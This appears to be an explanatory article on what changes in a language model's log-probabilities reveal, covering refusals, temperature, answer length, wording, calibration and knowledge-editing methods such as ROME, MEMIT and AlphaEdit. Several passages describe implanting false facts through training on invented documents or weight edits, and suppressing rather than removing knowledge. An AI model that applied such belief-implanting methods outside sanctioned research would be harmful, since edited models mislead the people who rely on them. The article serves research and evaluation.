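# Knowledge Editing, Preference Training and Refusal Training in Language Models: What a Log-Probability Shift Shows

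## Four explanations for a change in a model's token probabilities

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Chatbots write their replies by repeating this computation. Researchers also use the probabilities directly, by comparing the scores a model gives to a true sentence and a false one. If the true sentence scores higher after further training, the model may have learned the fact. It may also have already stored the fact and now favour a different answer than before, have stopped refusing the question, or have become more or less confident about everything. The scores alone often don't show which of these happened, and claims to have edited, censored or corrected a language model depend on it.

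### From a prompt to a probability

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) follows the prompt "New Orleans is in" through the network. Each token becomes a vector, or list of numbers, which passes through many layers of computation. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then reworks each token's vector separately. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. Only the last token's hidden state at the final layer determines the prediction, so anything in the prompt that bears on the next word, such as the "New" before "Orleans", has to reach that vector by the end.

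The model then multiplies this final vector by a large table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The result for a column is that token's logit, a score that can be any number, positive or negative. As *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) sets out, a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

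P(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ exp(z_v)

Here z_w is the logit of token w, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens: Sydney with a logit of 4, Canberra with 2 and Melbourne with 1. Softmax gives Sydney 84%, Canberra 11% and Melbourne 4%. Because the probabilities must add up to one, a fall in Sydney's logit can raise Canberra's probability even if Canberra's logit doesn't change.

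Most answers are several tokens long. The joint probability of those tokens is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) starts from this decomposition. Researchers usually take the natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and call the result the log-probability. Canberra's 11% is a log-probability of about −2.2.

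### Pretraining and post-training

Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine all these computations, in two phases. In the first phase, pretraining, the model receives the beginning of a passage, such as a Wikipedia article, and predicts the next token. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on over 30 trillion tokens, in 119 languages and dialects, in the first of three pretraining stages, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions.

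Post-training is the later training that shapes how a model responds. In one common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes several answers to a prompt, people rate them, and training makes the highly rated answers more probable. Preference training in general uses pairs of responses and moves the model towards one response in each pair. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain questions, either because it lacks the answer or because a policy forbids giving it. Knowledge editing is a separate technique in which researchers change a model so that it treats one chosen claim as true, while leaving its other facts unchanged.

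### Canberra against Sydney

Suppose a model usually outputs "Sydney" when someone asks for the capital of Australia. After its developers train it further, it gives "Canberra" a higher probability than before.

The training may have added the fact. In that case, nothing in the network previously tied the Australian capital to Canberra more than to any other Australian city, and now something does. Or the model may once have had the fact, lost it in an earlier round of training, and regained it in this one. Either way, the model should also do better on related questions, such as where Parliament House stands or which city an ambassador to Australia is likely to live in.

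Perhaps the model could already produce "Canberra" before the training. It would have filled in the right city when given half an encyclopaedia entry on the Australian parliament, but answered the bare question with "Sydney", which appears far more often in ordinary writing. In that case, the training changed only which of the two answers the model favours when asked the bare question.

The model may decline less often. Suppose that, out of 100 replies, it used to decline 80 times, answer Sydney 12 times and answer Canberra 8 times. If training cuts the refusals to 20 without changing the ratio between the two answers, the model will answer Sydney 48 times and Canberra 32 times. The correct answer, Canberra, is then four times as probable, but 60% of the model's answers are still wrong.

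The training may instead have rescaled the model's confidence. Halving all three logits in the example above flattens the distribution, so Canberra rises from 11% to 23%, though Sydney still leads with 63%. If Canberra had already been in the lead, scaling the logits up would also have raised its probability.

Post-training can affect these things separately. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models with their post-trained versions, mainly in the Llama and Mistral families. They used simple statements, such as which country a city is in, to find the places in the network where a fact influences the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, these places hardly moved, with correlations of 0.98 or more between the base and post-trained models. But the hidden-state pattern associated with refusing harmful requests differed between them. Base and post-trained models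 also differed in confidence, and Du and colleagues could not trace that difference to the "entropy neurons" that earlier work had linked to logit scaling. So when post-training changes an answer, new factual knowledge is only one possible explanation. However, the statements were easy and undisputed, and obscure facts may behave differently.

### Three working definitions of knowing

Two of the four explanations turn on whether the model knew the fact beforehand, and researchers use "know" in at least three senses.

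One sense of knowledge is ranking the right answer above the wrong ones. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures this by pairing every correct answer to a question ("Paris", "the city of Paris") with every plausible wrong one ("London", "NYC"). The model's knowledge, K, is the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score. Averaging K over all rewordings of the question gives the degree to which the model knows the fact, and a value of 1 means full knowledge. Knowledge in this sense always depends on how answers are scored, because the score may come from token probabilities or from a probe, a small classifier that reads the hidden states and estimates whether an answer is correct.

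An older and more familiar test is to ask the model a question and grade its reply. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, collected eight replies to each question from 13 models and required more than half of the gradable replies to be correct. To count as knowing a fact, a model has to pass on two wordings and in both directions. For example, a model may be able to say where the band Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Encoding a fact is a weaker condition, which the model meets if it can supply the missing fact when given the original Wikipedia passage up to that point. The strongest models they tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98% of 2,150 facts but failed to recall 25 to 33% of facts unless they could reason before answering.

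The most demanding sense of knowledge requires a model to use a fact consistently across related questions. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, tested for this consistency, but preferred the word "belief" because philosophers traditionally require more of knowledge. A model that accepts "a viper is a vertebrate" should also accept that a viper has a brain, and if it denies that a viper has a brain, it should deny that a viper is a vertebrate. Their models got the first kind of inference right 86% of the time and the second 17% of the time. They gave the same answer to two wordings of a question in 70% of cases on one set of questions, and in only 26% on another. The models had about 100 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards, so the tests are more useful today than the 2021 results.

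Herrmann and Levinstein moved the question inside the network. They ask what a pattern in the hidden states must do before it deserves the name of a belief, and give four standards, each a matter of degree:

- accuracy: it is mostly right on matters where the model ought to be right;
- coherence: it respects logic and does not change when someone rewords the sentence;
- uniformity: the same way of reading it works for cities, numbers and other subjects;
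- use: the model relies on it when it computes its output.

For the last of these they imagine a buyer who wants to save money and is choosing between a $50 record player and a $75 one. If an experimenter shifts the model's hidden state for "75 is bigger than 50" towards false, and the model then recommends the $75 player as cheaper, the model was relying on that state. A probe's accuracy alone is weak evidence that it detects truth, because other properties, such as being widely believed, coincide with truth on most test sets. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to the data behind one well-known probe, its accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

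They were sceptical that behaviour alone could reveal stable beliefs in a language model. Newer evidence weakens that doubt for strong models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 16 differently framed prompts about each of 500 cases in three settings: kidney-disease screening, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. From some of the replies they inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the others. The predictions ordered the replies correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time for the most capable models, and much less often for weaker ones. However, Smolin and Wilder measured only whether a model's beliefs were coherent, and coherent beliefs can still be false.

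Here, a model knows a fact to the extent that it gives and relies on the true answer across reworded and related questions. If an experiment measured only how the model ranks answers, or only which answers it produces, "ranks" or "produces" is more accurate than "knows".

Whether a model counts as knowing a fact can depend on the definition used. Gekhman and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo", which also counted as correct, 1%. Its token probabilities ranked only three of eight answer pairs correctly, and "Volvo Buses" never occurred in 1,000 sampled replies. A probe on the same model's hidden states ranked all eight pairs correctly. The model therefore knew the answer fully by the probe's ranking but mostly did not by its token probabilities,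 and someone who asked it would have concluded that it had mistaken the bus for the BMW engine. The study used only one wording for each question, so it does not show whether the model could have used the fact consistently. In about 7% of the questions, the probe ranked the answers perfectly even though none of the 1,000 sampled replies was correct.

The choice of definition also affects whether a change counts as adding a fact or favouring a different answer. Suppose further training makes Gemma reply "Volvo Buses". The training added a fact if we judge by what the model produces, but if we judge by the probe, the model already had the fact and the training got the model to state it.

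### Updated, deleted, censored, uncensored

Each of these words assumes one of the explanations. Saying that a fact has been "updated" implies that the model's knowledge changed. Hase and colleagues counted a belief as updated when the model's output changed, and acknowledged that this misses changes in the underlying probabilities that leave the top answer the same. The measure can also count a belief as updated when only the model's preference among answers it already knew has changed.

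Saying that knowledge was "deleted" is the same claim in reverse. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, separates methods meant to remove knowledge from those meant only to suppress it. Removal methods change the parameters, though the survey expresses doubt that anyone can guarantee complete and irreversible erasure. Suppression methods aim to keep the model from generating the material, and can act on the prompt, the hidden states or the logits. A user who asks for the material directly may see the same result from both. The difference is important to someone who has a legal duty to erase personal data or is worried about dangerous instructions, because suppressed material may come back under another prompt or after more training.

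To say that a model has been uncensored is to assume that it already knew the suppressed facts. The claim therefore rules out new learning, and it needs evidence for doing so. For example, *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (Sanchez, 2026) describes a small add-on to Qwen3 models as correcting the suppression of political facts that the models had retained.

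In practice, several of these explanations apply at once. A model fine-tuned on a thousand geography questions with short correct answers may learn a few capitals it didn't know, switch from Sydney to Canberra on the bare question, stop declining to answer, and grow more confident in every city it names. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found such a mixture in *Believe It or Not*, when they trained a Llama model on invented documents to implant false facts. Some of the facts concerned events later than the model's training data. The original model declined to answer questions about these events half the time, on the grounds that they were too recent, while the retrained model declined a fifth of the time. The number of replies containing an answer therefore rose from 50 in 100 to 80 in 100. This alone would make each answer appear 1.6 times as often, even if retraining had not changed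 the balance between true and false answers. Slocum and colleagues therefore scored only the replies that gave an answer.

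## What a log-probability comparison measures

Experiments on a model's factual answers usually compare the log-probabilities of a true answer and one or more false ones. The margin is the log-probability of the true answer minus that of the highest-scoring false one. A positive margin means the true answer ranks first, and a change of sign is a ranking flip.

A general drop in refusals does not change the margin, which is the difference in log-probability between two answers. Rescaling the model's confidence changes the margin's size, but cannot change its sign if the answers are one token long. Learning a new fact and learning a new preference between two known answers can both change the sign. They can also produce identical margins, so we cannot tell them apart from the margin on a single question. The margin also depends on the answers' length and wording and on the choice of rival answers,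 which are all unrelated to what the model knows.

### Refusals

The attempt probability is the probability that a model gives some answer, true or false, instead of declining. The probability of "Canberra" is therefore a product, in which the vertical bar means "given":

P(Canberra) = P(attempt) × P(Canberra | attempt)

In logarithms, log P(attempt) is one term in the score of every answer, so it cancels when we subtract Sydney's score from Canberra's:

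margin = log P(Canberra | attempt) − log P(Sydney | attempt)

The table gives invented probabilities for two models that often decline to name the Australian capital.

| | Declines | Canberra | Sydney | Other answers | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, before training | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| Model A, after training | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| Model B, before training | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.01 | −0.69 |
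| Model B, after training | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.69 |

Training reduces how often model A declines to answer from 90% to 10%, without changing the proportions among its answers. Every answer becomes nine times as probable, so the log-probability of Canberra, the true answer, rises by ln 9, or 2.20. Sydney's rises by the same amount, so the margin between them stays at ln 2, or 0.69. A researcher who tracked only Canberra might report its rise as recovered knowledge.

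In model B, training swaps the probabilities of the two cities, so the right capital now ranks first. The model still declines to answer nine times out of ten, so someone chatting with it would hardly notice the change. It would therefore be wrong to report that model B now usually answers with the right capital.

The cancellation works only if refusals reduce the probability of every answer by the same proportion, and a policy might target one answer. For example, suppose a model would say Canberra 60% of the time and Sydney 30%, but its developers trained it to decline in 95% of the cases where it would have said Canberra. Canberra falls to 3%, Sydney stays at 30%, and the margin is −2.30. Removing the policy brings the margin back to 0.69 and reverses the ranking, although the model has learned nothing.

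Researchers can estimate the attempt probability directly by sampling replies and counting refusals. They can then compare the true and false answers among the remaining replies, as Slocum and colleagues did with their implanted facts.

### Rescaled confidence

Temperature is a number that divides every logit before the softmax step. Chatbot developers use it as a setting, and a high temperature makes the output more varied. Training can have the same effect if it enlarges or shrinks all the logits together. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, work with the inverse of the temperature, β. Rescaling replaces each probability p by p^β and then divides by the new total so that the probabilities again add up to one. For two one-token answers to the same prompt, that total cancels:

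new margin = β × old margin

Because β is positive, the sign cannot change, so a flip between one-token answers rules out pure rescaling as the explanation. Mattei and Loureiro also prove that, among methods that compute new logits as a linear function of the old ones, only temperature scaling always keeps the same option first.

However, rescaling can look like a drop in refusals. If each outcome in the table were a single token, doubling model A's temperature would cut its refusals from 90% to 65% and raise Canberra from 6% to 17%, a log-probability increase of 1.02. The margin would halve to 0.35, whereas a uniform drop in refusals would leave it at 0.69. Over many questions, pure rescaling multiplies every one-token margin by the same factor, so plotting new margins against old ones gives a straight line through the origin.

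Changing the temperature can reverse the ranking of two answers that are more than one token long. For example, suppose a prompt allows only two first tokens, each followed by one of two second tokens. At a temperature of 1, one answer has step probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.30. Another has 0.4 and 0.8, which multiply to 0.32, so it ranks first. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities at each step and renormalises them. The 0.6 becomes 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 0.69, and the 0.4 becomes 0.31. The 0.5 doesn't change, because its alternative is also 0.5, and the 0.8 rises to 0.94. The products are now about 0.35 and 0.29, so the 0.6 and 0.5 answer ranks first.

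The order reverses because the probabilities are renormalised at each token. Squaring the probabilities of the complete answers would give 0.09 and 0.10 before renormalisation, so the second answer would still lead. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that lowering the temperature token by token is not equivalent to sharpening complete answers, and call the belief that it is a common misconception. Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, describe the token-by-token procedure as "myopic" because it adjusts each token without accounting for what can follow. In a two-token example from *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), sharpening complete answers puts 21% of the probability on answers that begin with a token whose continuations are all uncertain, while lowering the temperature token by token puts 31% there.

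Sharpening, which concentrates a model's existing probabilities on the complete answers that were already most likely, can also make the model more accurate without any training. Karan and Du sampled answers from base models in this way. They nearly matched reinforcement learning on a set of mathematics problems and outperformed it on a set of programming problems.

A researcher can control for this with little compute by rescoring the original model at a range of temperatures. If any of them reproduces the flips, rescaling is enough to explain them. For short answers that differ in their first token, scoring only that token avoids the problem.

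### Answer length

Each additional token multiplies an answer's probability by a number no greater than one, so the sum of the log-probabilities cannot rise as the answer gets longer. This favors short answers, and many researchers therefore divide the sum by the number of tokens. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of advanced mathematics questions, does this so that an option such as "(0,0)" isn't selected merely because it is short.

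Neither summed log-probabilities nor per-token averages are reliably better for picking the right answer. Holtzman, West and colleagues (*Surface Form Competition*, 2021) tested both on the largest GPT-3 model. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best continuation of a passage, sums found the right option 58% of the time and averages 77%. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, sums scored 74% and averages 67%. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that averaging may work because the usual way of splitting text into tokens makes most tokens about equally common. An answer's length in tokens would then roughly measure how rare its wording is, and dividing by length would partly correct for that rarity.

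Averaging causes a problem, however, when refusals are one of the explanations under test. A drop in refusals adds the same amount to every answer's summed score, but averaging divides this amount by the answer's length, so it no longer cancels when answers of different lengths are compared. In model A, for example, the "other answers" could be a single two-token answer, "Alice Springs", with "Canberra" as one token. Before training, Canberra's average is ln 0.06, or −2.81, while that of Alice Springs is half of ln 0.01, or −2.30. Alice Springs ranks first, even though Canberra is six times as probable. After training, the averages are −0.62 for Canberra and −1.20 for Alice Springs, so the ranking flips although only the refusal rate changed.

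The safest remedy is to pick rival answers with the same number of tokens as the true answer. If that is impossible, researchers can report both scores, but only the sum supports the argument that refusals cancel.

### Several wordings for one answer

A model spreads its probability over every string it could write, including many ways of giving the same answer. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. In one of their examples, GPT-3 is asked which North American nation has the most people, and it gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". If the experimenter lists "U.S. of A." instead of "USA", "Canada" gets the higher probability, because few people write it that way.

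Training that changes only a model's wording can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model gives "United States" a probability of 0.45, "USA" 0.15 and "Canada" 0.25, and the experimenter compares only "USA" with "Canada". The log-probability of "USA" minus that of "Canada" is −0.51. Further training on text full of abbreviations swaps the probabilities of "United States" and "USA", which raises the difference to 0.59, although the total probability of the right country is still 0.60.

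The obvious correction is to add up the probabilities of all the wordings of each answer. For a competition on detecting false statements about images, *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) added up the probabilities of five forms of "True", which differ in capitalization or a leading space, and compared the total with the corresponding total for "False". This works well with two possible labels, but nobody can list every way of naming a country or describing an event. If the experimenter lists more wordings for the true answer than for the false one, the true answer gains an unfair advantage.

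Wordings outside the candidate set (the answers the experimenter chose to score) may not affect which answer ranks first. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, show that they cannot change the top answer if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two candidates. For example, if the top answer has a probability of 0.55 and the runner-up 0.35, only 0.10 is left. Even if all of it belonged to other wordings of the runner-up, the runner-up's total would be 0.45, which is still below 0.55.

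Before training, Model A passes this test only if refusals are excluded. The gap between the two cities is 0.03, and 0.91 of the probability lies outside them. Refusals make up 0.90 of that, and a refusal is not another way of saying "Sydney". The remaining 0.01 is too small to overturn the ranking. An experimenter who has measured refusals can therefore apply the test in cases where it would otherwise be useless.

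Wiegreffe and colleagues found in six models that the total probability of the listed answers can change almost independently of their ranking. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, putting the answer options in the prompt raised the average total from about 0% to 67%, even when the prompt left out the question. Adding the question raised the total by only three more points but raised accuracy by 12. The options therefore mostly showed the models which strings counted as answers, and the question helped them choose among those strings. Two of the base models were most accurate with the prompts that gave the listed answers the least probability. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and current models may not share their sensitivity to prompts.

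### Answers that are probable after any prompt

Holtzman and colleagues also proposed a correction that requires no list of wordings. It compares the answer's probability after the question with its probability after a short neutral prompt:

corrected score = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | neutral prompt)

For "The bar closed because", the neutral prompt is just "because". GPT-3 assigned a higher probability to the ending "it was crowded" than to "it was 3 AM". But including "The bar closed" raised the probability of "it was 3 AM" by a larger factor, so that ending, the correct one, has the higher corrected score. On CommonsenseQA, the correction increased the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 61% to 67%.

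To test whether wording was the problem, they reversed the sentences so that the model scored the same words ("the bar closed") after different beginnings. In the original order, "it was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and the equally good "it was 3:30AM" about −20, which makes the first more than fifty times as probable. In the reversed order, both scored about −12. The results over the whole test set were weaker. Plain scoring improved in four of the eight models, stayed the same in one and became slightly worse in three, including the two largest. The reversed sentences are sometimes less natural, which may have hidden part of the benefit.

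The correction can also penalise a right answer for being common. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that an answer that fits many questions has a high probability after a neutral prompt, so the subtraction lowers its score relative to rarer answers. They found that the correction helped when the prompt didn't list the options, but generally reduced the accuracy of the strongest instruction-tuned models they tested.

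Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, dealt with a related bias. When GPT-3 sorted encyclopaedia entries into 14 equally common topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", and it tended to choose topics whose names are frequent on the web. They measured this bias by replacing the input with a string that has no content, such as "N/A". After a prompt with one negative and one positive film review, GPT-3 rated "N/A" as positive with a probability of 62%, where an unbiased model would give 50%. Their correction, contextual calibration, divides each answer's probability by its probability for the empty input. (The name is unrelated to calibration in the statistical sense, which compares a model's confidence with how often it is right.)

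For fact-completion prompts such as "Obama was born in", the empty version was "N/A was born in". With no worked examples in the prompt, this correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 23.5% to 30.1%. With four examples, the benefit disappeared (62.0% against 61.8%), perhaps because the examples already showed what kind of answer was needed.

The same check works on a model before and after training. Suppose the margin of "Canberra" over "Sydney" rises from −1.0 to 1.0 after the prompt "The capital of Australia is", and from −2.0 to −0.2 after "The capital of N/A is". Subtracting the second margin from the first gives 1.0 before training and 1.2 afterwards. Only 0.2 of the 2.0 gain is specific to Australia. The training mostly made "Canberra" more probable relative to "Sydney" wherever a city could follow.

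Another country is a more natural control than "N/A". *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (2024) tests models with pairs of contexts and pairs of sentences, where each sentence fits one of the contexts. A model passes if each sentence is more probable in the context it fits. Each comparison scores the same sentence in both contexts, so length and wording stay fixed.

But refusals don't cancel in this comparison, because the two contexts are different prompts. If a model declines questions about Australia more often than questions about New Zealand, that alone may give "Canberra" a low log-probability after the Australian question. A researcher can remove both problems by subtracting the log-probability of "Wellington" from that of "Canberra" after each question, then subtracting one difference from the other. The first subtraction cancels the effect of refusals, provided they reduce the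 probability of both answers by the same proportion. The second cancels any constant advantage of one city's name.

### The choice of false rivals

A true answer can rank first because the experimenter left out a false answer that the model would have ranked higher. A model that ranks Sydney first as Australia's capital can still pass a test that offers only Canberra, Perth and Darwin. If the false options are Oslo and Lima, the model can pass just by associating Canberra with Australia. *MastermindEval* (2025), a benchmark based on the code-breaking game Mastermind, comes in two versions for this reason. In one, the false options are random codes, and in the other, each false option differs from the correct code by a single symbol.

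The number of rival answers also affects the result. Random guessing is right half the time with one rival and a fifth of the time with four. Adding a rival can lower the margin but never raise it. Two studies that use different numbers of rivals are therefore not directly comparable, even if both report how often the true answer ranked first.

The comparison is most misleading when training targets the same false answer that the test uses. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, Canberra, a probability of 0.30, Sydney 0.50 and Melbourne 0.10. Training then lowers Sydney to 0.05, and Melbourne rises to 0.55. Canberra's log-probability margin over Sydney rises from −0.51 to 1.79, although Canberra stays at 0.30 and the model is still usually wrong. Success scores in knowledge editing that compare only the new answer with the old one have the same weakness.

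To guard against this problem, experimenters can fix the list of rival answers before training and include wrong answers sampled from the model before and after training. They can also keep some rival answers out of the training data and report how much probability falls outside the list.

### Supplied answers and written ones

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes the standard procedure, in which the experimenter supplies the answers and picks the one with the highest log-probability. The model computes the probability of each token given the earlier tokens of the supplied answer, whether or not it would have generated them. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) compared free generation with four other ways of determining a model's choice, including scoring the answer text and scoring only its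 label. The choice attributed to a model depended on the method.

Refusals widen the gap between how a model scores an answer and what it writes. The prompt "The capital of Australia is" already begins an answer, so the probability that the model attempts one is near one from the start. An experiment that scores cities after those words could therefore miss a large change in refusals. If the prompt is a user's question in chat format, the model can decline, but it might also begin a correct reply with "The capital". The score for "Canberra" as the first word then reflects how often the model answers in one word. Training on short answers would raise the scores for both "Canberra" and "Sydney".

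Scoring right after the question also gives the model no chance to reason first, which Calderon and colleagues found was sometimes necessary for recalling a fact. For all these reasons, a log-probability comparison needs a second measurement, in which the model writes its own replies and graders sort them into true, false and declined. A modest shift in probability may not show up in a small number of replies. The margin is more sensitive to such shifts, so each measurement can reveal changes that the other misses.

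### The same claim under two conditions

Recent work combines several of these corrections by keeping the claim fixed and changing what comes before it. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, put a claim after a description of factual statements and then after a description of non-factual ones:

evidence = log P(claim | factual) − log P(claim | non-factual)

Rare words or clumsy grammar lower a claim's probability in both cases, and the subtraction removes whatever the two scores have in common. Srey and colleagues divide by the claim's length and average over five wordings of the two descriptions.

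The test used 48,680 short true and false statements in eight languages, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of 12 models from the Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, where guessing gives 0.5. A statement's probability after the factual description alone reached an AUROC of 0.63, and its probability after the non-factual one reached 0.60. Using the difference between the two probabilities as the score reached 0.69. Dividing by length barely changed the results here, presumably because both probabilities are for the same text.

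The gain is real but modest, and asking the models whether each statement was true worked equally well. The method did best in English, at 0.78, and was close to guessing in Hindi, at 0.58. It also measures only what a model associates with the word "factual". If a model's training data presented a false official account of an event as fact, that account may well score higher than the true one.

Format and post-training affect the score too. Base models scored 0.74 without a chat template, while instruction-tuned models scored 0.65 with one. The statements were short and mostly simple, so a drop of this size between a base model and its post-trained version is weak evidence that post-training removed facts.

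Srey and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-4B to give a Hindi statement the same evidence score as its English translation, without using labels for which statements were true. On Hindi statements outside the training set, AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.71. The model already separated true from false statements much better in English, so the training probably made existing knowledge available in Hindi. The scores alone don't rule out new learning, however.

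The model also wrote biographies of 50 people, and another language model checked the claims. Before the training, the Hindi biographies averaged 11.7 claims, of which 3.2 were correct. After it, they averaged 10.9, of which 3.6 were correct. An alternative training method, which matched both underlying log-probabilities to the English ones instead of only their difference, raised the share of correct claims by almost as much, from 27% to 32%. But that share rose because the model made fewer claims, only 8.3 per biography, and the number of correct claims fell from 3.2 to 2.7.

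## Knowledge editing and the tests of whether a fact was learned

When researchers edit a fact in a model, such as who runs a company, they have usually counted the edit as successful if the model then gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. In 2025 several groups tested edited models in other ways, by letting them write freely, negating the prompts, mentioning the old answer first, or asking about the fact's consequences. Many edits that had passed the usual test failed these other tests.

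### How locate-then-edit methods work

CounterFact, a common test set, pairs each prompt with the true answer and a false one for the edit to implant. For the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is", the true answer is "French", and the edit should make the model answer "English". The test set uses false answers because a model is unlikely to have learned them in pretraining. If the model starts to answer "English", the edit can't simply have brought out something it had already learned.

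The dominant methods look for a place in the network that strongly affects the answer and change the weights there, which is why researchers call them locate-then-edit methods. The original one is ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) gives a compact account of the procedure, which has four steps:

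1. Choose a token and a layer. The token is normally the last one of the subject, at the end of "Darrieux". To choose the layer, researchers use causal tracing: they corrupt the model's input for the subject, restore the original hidden states one at a time, and look for the states that bring "French" back.
2. Record the key. In each layer, the small neural network that reworks a token's vector ends with a multiplication by a weight matrix, W. The vector that enters W at the chosen token is the key, k, and the output, Wk, is the value.
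3. Find a target value, m. With the weights held fixed, an optimiser adjusts the value until the model outputs "English".
4. Change W so that the key k produces m.

The simplest change that does this is

W′ = W + (m − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives m, as required. But the output for any other key q also moves, by the vector (m − Wk) times kᵀq / kᵀk. If this ratio is 0.3 for another French actress, the output for her moves 30% as far. ROME limits this spillover by using statistics about keys from a large body of text. The matrix ROME adds is the product of one column and one row, so it has rank one. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this property to work out which layer of a model someone has edited.

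MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), handles about 100 times as many edits as earlier methods and spreads them over several layers. ROME requires the key to produce the target exactly, while MEMIT settles for the closest overall fit, as *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains. If K holds the keys of all the new facts and M their targets, the change to one layer's matrix, as *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) writes it, is

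Δ = (M − WK) Kᵀ (C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

C summarises the keys that the layer already handles. Suppose we add one new fact whose key is a single number, k = 1. The output moves 1 / (C + 1) of the way to its target. If C is 0.25, because few existing keys resemble the new one, the output moves 80% of the way. If C is 4, it moves only 20%, which protects the existing facts but weakens the edit.

*AlphaEdit* (2024) describes a more recent method that protects existing facts more strictly. It confines the weight change Δ to the null space of K₀, the matrix of keys to be preserved, so that ΔK₀ = 0 and those keys produce the same values as before.

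All three methods attach the edit to a subject. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* points out that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits. The key in the first sentence belongs to "Cook" and the key in the second to "Apple", so changing the output for one key need not affect the output for the other.

### Efficacy, generalisation and locality

Most editing studies report three scores. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one, given the prompt used for the edit. Generalisation is the same share for rewordings of that prompt. Locality, or specificity, is the share of prompts about other subjects for which the answer does not change.

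An edit can score perfectly on efficacy and still damage the model's answers about other subjects. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* used ordinary fine-tuning to implant facts in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Efficacy reached 100%, but the model got nearly 90% of the prompts about neighbouring subjects wrong. ROME did much better on these prompts after a single edit. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that locality declined for both ROME and MEMIT over a sequence of edits to GPT-J, and that MEMIT lost about a third as many earlier edits as ROME. Large numbers of edits can also distort a model's confidence.

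Efficacy measures only whether the new answer scores higher than the old one, so an edit can count as a success even if the model now usually gives a third answer. The comparison generally uses the average log-probability per token, so a change in how often the model refuses can also flip the result when the two answers differ in length.

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures efficacy both by whether the new answer outscores the old one and by a stricter rule, that the model's output must match the new answer token for token. The paper used AlphaEdit to change facts from Wiki-Counterfact in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The new answer outscored the old one in 86.7% of cases but matched the output in only 42.0%. So in more than half of the apparent successes, the edit had moved the old answer below the new one without making the new one the model's reply. The gap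 was smaller on a version of CounterFact, where the figures were 96.4% and 86.0%.

Even a token-for-token match can overstate an edit's success, depending on how the experimenter collects the tokens. Many studies use teacher forcing, in which the model receives the correct earlier tokens of the answer instead of its own output. If the new answer is "Los Angeles" and the model begins with "New", the test still supplies "Los" and counts "Angeles" as correct if the model predicts it next. Such tests also stop after as many tokens as the answer contains, so they miss a reply that starts correctly and then contradicts itself.

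*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared the usual test with free generation, in which the model writes its own answer. The table gives the percentage of successful edits in Llama-2-7B-Chat, first under the usual test and then in free generation. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and MEND trains a second network to calculate the weight changes. ZsRE and QAEdit are sets of questions.

| Method | ZsRE | CounterFact | QAEdit |
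|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 / 56.2 | 100.0 / 86.7 | 100.0 / 61.1 |
| MEND | 96.7 / 28.8 | 99.7 / 47.8 | 94.2 / 33.3 |
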